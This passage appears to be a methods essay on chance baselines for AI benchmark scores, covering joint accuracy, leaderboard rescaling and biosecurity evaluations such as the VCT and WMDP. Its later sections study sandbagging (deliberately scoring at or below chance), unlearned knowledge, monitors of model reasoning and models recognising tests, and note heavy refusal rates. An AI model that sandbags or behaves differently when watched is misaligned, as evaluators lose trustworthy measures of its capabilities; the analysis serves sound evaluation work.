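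The comparative questions, in which an agent compares three to five devices, also contain a closed field, where the agent names the device most at risk. Equal numbers of questions have three, four and five devices, so a random guess at this field is right 26% of the time on average. The rest of the answer is mostly precise numbers and times, which keeps joint chance near zero. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got only 4 of 150 answers (2.7%) fully right. Those four are good evidence that it can sometimes do the task, but if the answer were only the device's name, 4 out of 150 would be far worse than guessing.

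Function-calling benchmarks, which test whether a model requests the right tool with the right settings, often combine closed fields with ones that can be copied from the request. SO-Bench adapted its field-by-field comparison of answers from one of them, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Suppose a user asks an assistant to turn off the heating in the bedroom. The assistant has four tools, and the correct one takes a room and an on/off setting. A program that picks the tool and the setting at random and copies the room from the request would be right 1 time in 8, but the baseline would be zero if the room were treated as unguessable free text.

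The baseline matters most when every field is a yes/no judgement. PrimeVul, a 2024 benchmark of security flaws in software, pairs a vulnerable piece of code with its repaired version. In its strictest test, a model judges each piece separately and must be right about both. The researchers compared the results with random guessing and found that even GPT-4 did no better.

A coin-flipper gets both judgements right 25% of the time. More generally, a guesser that says "vulnerable" with probability q succeeds on a pair with probability

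q(1 − q)

which is highest at q = 1/2. Saying "vulnerable" 10% of the time gives 9%, and always giving the same answer gives zero. As on Vinoground, a biased model can therefore score well below chance.

### Finding errors in agent logs

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best joint accuracy on TRAIL, scoring 18.3% on logs of agents answering research questions and 5.0% on logs of agents repairing software. Deshpande and colleagues describe its combined result as "a mere 11%" and conclude that current models (in May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3) are poor at this task.

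*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), which tests another system on TRAIL, defines joint accuracy as the share of a model's reported errors that match a real one in both span and category. We can estimate chance from the size of the data set, which has 1,987 spans across 148 logs. With 20 categories, there are 39,740 possible reports. Human experts marked 841 errors, so at most 841 of these reports are correct. A guesser that picks a span and a category uniformly is therefore right about 2.1% of the time. Gemini's 18.3% is almost nine times this estimate, and its 5.0% is more than double it.

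The categories are very uneven, though. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 353 of the 841 errors, so the more common of the two must account for at least 177. A guesser that always reports that category, at a random span, would be right about 177 times in 1,987, or 8.9%. (If the grader divided by the number of real errors instead, a guesser that reported 841 errors would get the same score on average.)

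This is a rough estimate. It pools the two kinds of log, which may have different mixes of errors, and it would be lower if some spans contained several errors of the same category. It also uses the answer key to find the most common category. OpenAI's o3 scored 9.2% on the research logs, which is several times uniform chance but about the same as this guesser. Gemini scored 18.3% on the research logs, about double the guesser's score, and 5.0% on the software logs, below the guesser's score.

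The location score needs a baseline too. Of the 1,987 spans, 575 contain at least one error, so a random span has a 29% chance of containing one. *AgentCompass* (2025) reports location accuracies of 65.7% on the research logs and 25.0% on the software logs for its makers' own system, the best results in its comparison. If the score is the share of reported locations that contain an error, 65.7% is well above the overall chance level and 25.0% is slightly below it. The software logs may contain fewer errors per span, which would lower their chance level. An evaluator with the data could calculate the level for each kind of log.

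### Leaderboards that adjust for chance

A missing baseline also causes problems when a leaderboard averages raw scores from several tests, because 40% on a four-option test then counts the same as 40% on a ten-option test.

The second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran from 2024 to 2025, averaged chance-adjusted scores instead of raw ones. When a test had parts with different numbers of options, the leaderboard rescaled each part separately. Tests with open answers had a baseline of zero. *DataComp-LM*, a 2024 project for comparing collections of training data, used the same formula and called the result centred accuracy.

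Rescaling scores on a multi-part test requires the joint chance, and using the chance for one field can make the result meaningless. Suppose a model gets 30% of pairs right on a test like PrimeVul's. With the joint chance of 25%, its adjusted score is 7%. With the 50% chance for a single yes/no judgement, its adjusted score would be −40%, so a model slightly better than guessing would seem much worse than guessing.

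Some current rankings don't make this adjustment. The Structured Output Benchmark's overall score is a plain average of raw measures, so its floor can be as high as 57%. Hugging Face's rescaling wouldn't necessarily have fixed this, because a leaderboard that gives every open-answer test a baseline of zero would ignore the marks available for correct structure.

### What guidance asks for

General guidance on benchmark quality includes random baselines. *BetterBench*, a 2024 checklist from Stanford researchers, has an item on whether a benchmark reports random performance. The rubric in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* also covers semi-informed guesses.

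When answers have several parts, more than one baseline can satisfy a request for "random performance". TRAIL could report the 5% chance of picking a given category out of 20, the 29% chance that a random span contains an error, the 2.1% joint chance for a uniform guesser, or the 8.9% joint chance for a guesser that always names a common category. Only the last two can be compared with joint accuracy.

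For tests with complicated schemas, the practical way to find the baseline is to write the guesser as a program and run it through the benchmark's own grader. SO-Bench's grader is public, so anyone could measure how the default rules score without the images. The same run would give both the per-field and whole-output baselines, including the effects of tolerances, skipped fields and nested structures that a formula would probably miss.

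## Do safety evaluations report joint chance?

Safety evaluations test whether an AI system could help someone cause serious harm, or whether people would notice if it misbehaved. Some score multi-part answers as strictly as capability benchmarks do. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is a useful example because it describes each test's format in detail. Anyone can download Beam, so the company had to judge before release whether the model could help with biological or chemical weapons.

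These are seven of the automated tests it used. All seven also compare Beam with twelve other open models.

| Test | Answer | Reference score given | Chance for a uniform guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Every correct statement out of 4 to 10 | Experts, 33% | 0.1% to 6.3% per question |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Every correct statement out of 4 to 10 | Experts, 21.1% | 0.1% to 6.3% per question |
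| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Every correct statement | Experts, 31% | Depends on the number of statements |
| World-Class Biology | Free text | Experts, 14% | Near 0 |
| ABC-Bench Fragment Design | A set of DNA fragments that passes four checks | None | Near 0 |
| BioTIER | Answer or refuse | None | 50% if both kinds of request count equally |
| WMDP-Chem | One of four options | Random guess, 25% | 25% |

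Only the test with a single answer per question has a stated chance level. The three select-all tests, for which chance is harder to calculate, have an expert score instead. Other developers may report their tests differently.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. The July 2026 version has 279 questions, and Reflection AI used only the 107 that don't need images. A model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

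A guesser that tosses a coin for each statement has an average joint chance of 1.8% over the test if all lengths from 4 to 10 statements are equally common.

Beam scored 52% and the experts 21.1%, so both did far better than this guesser. That would be true even if every question had only four statements. Adjusting for a chance level of 1.8% lowers Beam's score by one point, to 51%. Leaving out the baseline therefore doesn't affect the conclusion that Beam knows a lot of practical virology.

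A better-informed guesser could score higher. If every question had exactly one correct statement and the guesser knew this, ticking one at random would be right 15.7% of the time with the same mix of lengths. Even this extreme case is below the experts' score. A guesser that ticks every box would be right whenever all the statements are true, which could be a problem if the answer key contained many such questions. Anyone with the key could check this quickly.

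The joint score also makes the experts look worse than they probably are. The table shows how many individual statements a test-taker would have to judge correctly to get these scores, assuming independent errors.

| Statements per question | Joint chance (%) | Statements right for a score of 21.1% (%) | Statements right for a score of 52% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3 | 68 | 85 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 80 | 91 |
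| 10 | 0.1 | 86 | 94 |

Beam's score is two and a half times the experts' score, but with seven statements per question, that would require accuracy on individual statements only 11 percentage points higher than theirs. If errors cluster in the hard questions, both figures would be lower.

Chance levels matter more when comparing tests. Beam scored 62.4% on WMDP-Chem, a set of 408 four-option questions about chemistry relevant to weapons, and 52% on the VCT. After adjusting for chance, the scores are 50% and 51%. Reflection describes the WMDP-Chem result as showing limited capabilities, and the VCT result as placing Beam among the strongest models. That makes sense as a ranking, because other models reached 78.2% on WMDP-Chem, but Beam is about halfway between chance and a perfect score on both tests.

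### What an expert baseline measures

An expert baseline compares a model with people who know the subject, but it doesn't show how much of the score someone could get without any knowledge. On a hard four-option test, for instance, experts might score 30%. A model that scored 35% would beat them, but its chance-adjusted score would be only 13%. The experts' adjusted score would be 7%, which might mean the questions are bad.

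The random baseline can help check the expert baseline. Experts scored about twelve times the estimated joint chance on the VCT, so knowledge helps in answering its questions.

Expert scores also depend on which questions each expert answered. SecureBio notes that its experts often answer only a subset. For the molecular biology and human pathogen tests, the subsets matched each person's expertise, while the models had to answer every question. The experts might have scored lower on the full tests, so a model that beats their score has arguably passed a harder test than they did. The 33% reference figure for molecular biology is a score that exceeds the median expert's, not an average, so the median itself could be lower.

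For many release decisions, comparing a model with experts is more relevant than comparing it with chance. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones. It bases the second judgement partly on the finding that Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that had ruled out the higher rating for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. These weaknesses limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise. Nobody doubts that either model does better than random guessing, so a chance level would add little to that decision.

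Reflection AI's trial of Beam had no group working without a model, so it has no baseline for measuring how much Beam helps novices. The trial gave 20 people without a science background five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus on paper, ten with help from Beam and ten with help from another open model, Kimi K3. Seventeen scored zero, and one Kimi user accounted for about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial can only compare the two models with each other. That comparison is what Reflection needed to assess whether releasing Beam would add to existing risks.

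### Refusals

A model that refuses to answer can look like one that doesn't know. On the VCT and the other two select-all tests, Reflection AI counts a refusal as a wrong answer. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of these tests but did very well on the ones they answered. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the questions and gets 60% of the rest right. Its raw score is 6%, about what it would get by tossing a coin for each statement on questions with four statements.

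Reporting the refusal rate and the accuracy on answered questions solves most of this problem. Some uncertainty remains because the refused questions may have been harder or easier than the others.

BioTIER measures refusals directly, using 398 dangerous requests that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Beam refused 64.6% of the dangerous requests and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones, so its combined score on all 542 would be 73.3%. A program that refused everything would get 73.4%, because most of the requests are dangerous. Reflection reports the two groups separately, which makes the difference obvious, since the program would get 100% on the dangerous requests and 0% on the harmless ones.

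### When chance is the target

In most tests, developers want a model to score far above chance, but researchers trying to remove hazardous knowledge from a model want it to score near chance. They often measure success with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a 2024 benchmark that covers biology, computer security and chemistry. All its questions have four options, so researchers tend to treat a score near 25% as a sign that the knowledge is gone.

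Sampling error alone makes it hard to establish that a model's knowledge is gone. A score of 25% on the 408 chemistry questions has a 95% confidence interval from about 21% to 29%. At the upper end, the model could know about 6% of the answers and guess the rest. To claim that the knowledge is gone, researchers would have to decide how much remaining knowledge they could accept and show that the interval excludes anything above that.

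A model can also have the knowledge and still score 25%. In Reflection AI's version of WMDP-Chem, the evaluator takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability, instead of having the model write an answer. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 60% when A is right and 50% when it is wrong. The evaluator always takes A, so the model gets 25% on a balanced test, but its probabilities still contain information about the answers. An evaluator could detect this by comparing each letter's probability on the questions where it is correct with its probability on the others.

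Other methods can bring the knowledge back. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues found that further training on ten unrelated examples was enough to recover most of the hazardous abilities in models treated with a leading removal method. The knowledge was still in the models but had been hard to reach with ordinary questions.

The true floor of a multiple-choice test may also be above 25%, because some questions contain clues to their answers. The correct option might be the longest, or the only one that fits the grammar of the question. If a model uses clues like these to answer 20% of the questions correctly and guesses the rest, it scores 40% without any knowledge of weapons. On the legal questions mentioned earlier, a model that saw only the options got 38.3%.

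If a model without the relevant knowledge could still score 40% by using shortcuts in the questions, a model that scores 25%, which is uniform chance, has lost the ability to use those shortcuts too. The treatment may have disrupted how the model responds to anything on the topic instead of removing facts, so a score at uniform chance should make researchers more suspicious of the result.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents about biological threats from the training data and then trained models from scratch. Because the WMDP biology questions contain shortcuts, they also tested the models on a subset that is harder to solve with them and on a version that doesn't show the answer options together. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on text about biological threats, which is much better evidence of missing knowledge than a score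 near chance. However, they could still use the information if it was in the prompt.

A low joint score is even weaker evidence that knowledge is gone. Suppose a model still judges 60% of the statements correctly on a select-all test with seven statements per question. If its errors are independent, it would get 2.8% of the questions fully right, compared with 0.8% for a guesser. On 100 questions, those scores would often be hard to tell apart, though the difference between 60% and 50% on the 700 individual statements would usually be clear.

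### Scores below chance

A model that knows the answers might get them wrong on purpose, for example to avoid restrictions. Researchers call this sandbagging. On a four-option test, it can push the score below the 25% expected from random guessing. A score well below 25% suggests sandbagging because a model has to know the right answers to avoid them consistently. Psychologists use the same reasoning to detect people who fake memory loss.

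With 100 four-option questions, a guesser gets 17 or fewer right about 4% of the time, so a score that low suggests the model is avoiding correct answers. This test detects avoidance more often when the model knows more of the answers. A model that knows half the answers, deliberately misses those and guesses the rest averages 12.5% and gets 17 or fewer right about 93% of the time. If it knows only a tenth of them, it averages 22.5% and gets 17 or fewer right about 11% of the time.

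The method hardly works on joint scores, where chance is already close to zero. In the monitoring task, a guesser gets all 100 reports wrong 61% of the time. A monitor that knows half the answers and deliberately misses them gets all 100 wrong 78% of the time. A score of zero therefore barely helps to distinguish the two.

| Test | Joint chance (%) | Items needed before "all wrong" is significant at 5% |
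|---|---|---|
| Four-option question | 25 | 11 |
| Select-all, four statements | 6.25 | 47 |
| Select-all, seven statements | 0.78 | 382 |
| Monitor's report | 0.5 | 598 |

The 107 VCT questions would not be enough. If their lengths are spread evenly from 4 to 10 statements, a random guesser would get every question wrong about 14% of the time.

Scoring the fields separately helps reveal below-chance performance. The monitor's yes/no answer about whether a fault occurred has a chance level of 50%, and a guesser gets 41 or fewer out of 100 right only about 4% of the time. But a model could fail a joint test on purpose without getting every field wrong. If it judged six of the seven statements in each question correctly and the last one incorrectly, it would get 86% of the statements right but none of the questions.

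It would be suspicious if a model got only 14% of statements wrong but got none of 100 seven-statement questions fully right. If its errors were independent, it should get about 34% of the questions fully right, and getting none would be practically impossible. An evaluator would still have to rule out an innocent explanation, such as each question containing one especially difficult statement.

Grading errors can also cause low scores. Some models copied a dollar sign from Reflection AI's answer template into their replies, and the grading program treated those answers as missing. Reflection removes the sign before grading. Otherwise, a model could score zero on questions it answered correctly.

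A more serious limitation is that a capable model can aim for chance instead of zero. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on questions about dangerous topics while maintaining their performance elsewhere. They also showed that models can target particular scores. So although a score well below chance is strong evidence of avoidance, a score at chance doesn't rule it out.

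Comparing a model with itself avoids the need for a chance level. In one of the tests Reflection used, some prompts tell the model that it will be deleted if it shows advanced knowledge. The evaluator collects 30 answers to each question with this warning and 30 without it, then uses a random 18 from each set to find the questions on which the warning clearly increases wrong answers. A question with 12 wrong answers out of 18 with the warning and six out of 18 without it would just qualify. Because some questions will qualify by luck, the evaluator measures the effect using only the remaining 12 answers from each set.

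This method works for joint scores as well as single answers. A fall from 52% to 10% on the VCT would be obvious, even though both scores are above chance. However, the model has to perform at its full ability in one of the two conditions, so the method would not detect a model that deliberately underperformed equally in both.

### Monitors and evaluation awareness

The same part of Reflection AI's report tests whether another model, the monitor, can detect such behaviour from Beam's written reasoning. In its simplest form, the measure, g-mean², multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor catches by the share of good cases it correctly passes. Random guessing therefore scores at most 25% on this joint measure, as with PrimeVul's pairs of code.

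Readers who assume a chance level of 50% will misread the results. On a test of whether a model defers to an authority figure's claimed answer, the monitor scored about 0.90 for Beam and between 0.5 and 0.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash, a comparable open model. A monitor that is right about 71% of the time on both good and bad cases would score 0.5, which is better than coin-flipping.

Reflection also checked whether Beam recognises safety tests, since a model that knows it is being tested might behave better than usual. Another AI model searched Beam's responses for statements that it was being tested. The baseline was the rate of such statements in ordinary use. This is sensible because it includes the searching model's false alarms and any habit Beam has of mentioning tests. Beam mentioned tests about as often in the safety evaluations as in ordinary use, except in deliberate attempts to get around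 its safeguards. Reflection acknowledges that a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Needham and colleagues, instead asked models directly. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83 for telling tests from real use, compared with 0.5 for random scores and 0.92 for people. With both baselines, readers can see that the models clearly had some ability, but less than people did. In a second task, models had to identify what a test was for. Needham and colleagues scored this task separately, which avoids the problem of combining a yes/no answer with a description.

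### Finding the step where an agent failed

People who supervise AI agents need to know where things went wrong, so tests of failure attribution are also relevant to safety. *StepFinder* presents a small trained model for this task and tests it on Who&When, the collection of 184 failed runs described earlier. Its results table includes a row for random guessing:

| Method | Algorithm-built teams (%) | Magentic-One (%) |
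|---|---|---|
| Random step | 15.08 | 4.60 |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 11.90 | 2.87 |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 14.02 | 7.47 |
| StepFinder | 29.63 | 22.99 |

GPT-4o did not have the correct answer to the team's original task in these runs. Without the random-guess row, a reader might take its score of 11.90% as a sign of modest ability.

The figures in the random row are consistent with an average of three runs of random guessing, and the standard deviation for Magentic-One is 3.54 percentage points, almost as large as the score. Calculating chance from the log lengths would give exact figures without simulation. The 15.08% is the third published value for chance on the algorithm-built logs, after 19.06% and about 12%.

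StepFinder's result on those logs is also less impressive when compared with a rule that ignores their content. Always naming the second step is right about 26% of the time, and StepFinder gets fewer than five more of the 126 logs right. Its scoring formula includes a term that favours early steps, and removing this term lowers its accuracy to 26.98%. StepFinder's lead is larger on Magentic-One, where it scores almost double the 12.1% for always naming the last step and still gets 20.11% without the position term.

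*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a newer benchmark with 220 failed runs. It gives the system under test more information than Who&When does, including the instructions and context each agent received. The paper reports how often each method names the right agent and how often it names the right step, but gives no random baseline and no joint score.

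The average log length gives a lower limit for the chance level. Logs from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, average 20.5 steps, so a random step is right at least 4.9% of the time. Logs from Magentic-One average 29.3 steps, which gives a limit of 3.4%. The real values are higher if the lengths vary. A guesser that picks a random step and copies the agent's name from the log gets the whole answer right equally often, as on Who&When.

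The best method reran parts of each failed run to check candidate steps. It found the right step in about 33% of cases for both systems, well above these limits. The weaker results are harder to distinguish from guessing. A method that repeatedly halves the log found the right step in 9.4% of the Captain-Agent runs, or about 8 of 85, without being given the task's correct answer. Guessing with a 4.9% chance of success per run would do at least as well about 6% of the time. On SWE-Agent, which repairs software, a method that reads one step at a time scored 6.8%. If those logs had 15 steps each, guessing would score 6.7%.

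The missing baseline also makes one of the main findings look smaller than it is. Giving the best static method the full information instead of just the agents' outputs raised its step accuracy from 17% to 30%, which Chen and colleagues describe as a 76% improvement. If chance is about 4%, the method's margin over chance doubled, from 13 to 26 percentage points.

Agent accuracy should be compared with a stronger baseline than a uniform guess. Agents that do practical work, such as browsing the web or editing code, caused roughly half or more of the failures. If one such agent were responsible for half the failures in Magentic-One, a program that always blamed it would score 50%. On that system, the halving method scored 38.5% and the best method scored 68.1%.

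The failure's position in the run might matter too. On Magentic-One, step accuracy was 8% for early failures and 52% for late ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that early mistakes are harder to find because their effects appear later. But a method that tends to predict late steps would show a similar pattern. Comparing how often the method predicts late steps with how often failures occur late would help separate the two explanations.

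### What the reporting standard asks for

STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to explain the answer format and scoring. Its section on baselines focuses on human performance. Developers should describe the people who took the test and give their results, or explain why there is no human baseline and offer another comparison.

This emphasis suits evaluations meant to test whether a model could replace or improve on human expertise. It also gives readers most of what they need to calculate chance. Reflection AI's description of the VCT is detailed enough for a good estimate, and readers could calculate the exact figure if they knew the number of questions of each length. Stating the result would take one more sentence, as it did for WMDP-Chem.

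STREAM also calls for measures of uncertainty, which can matter more than the chance baseline for strong models. Beam came first on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test with 61.0%, ahead of GLM-5.2 with 60.7%. Each model answered the 100 questions three times, so Beam's lead is one correct answer out of 300.
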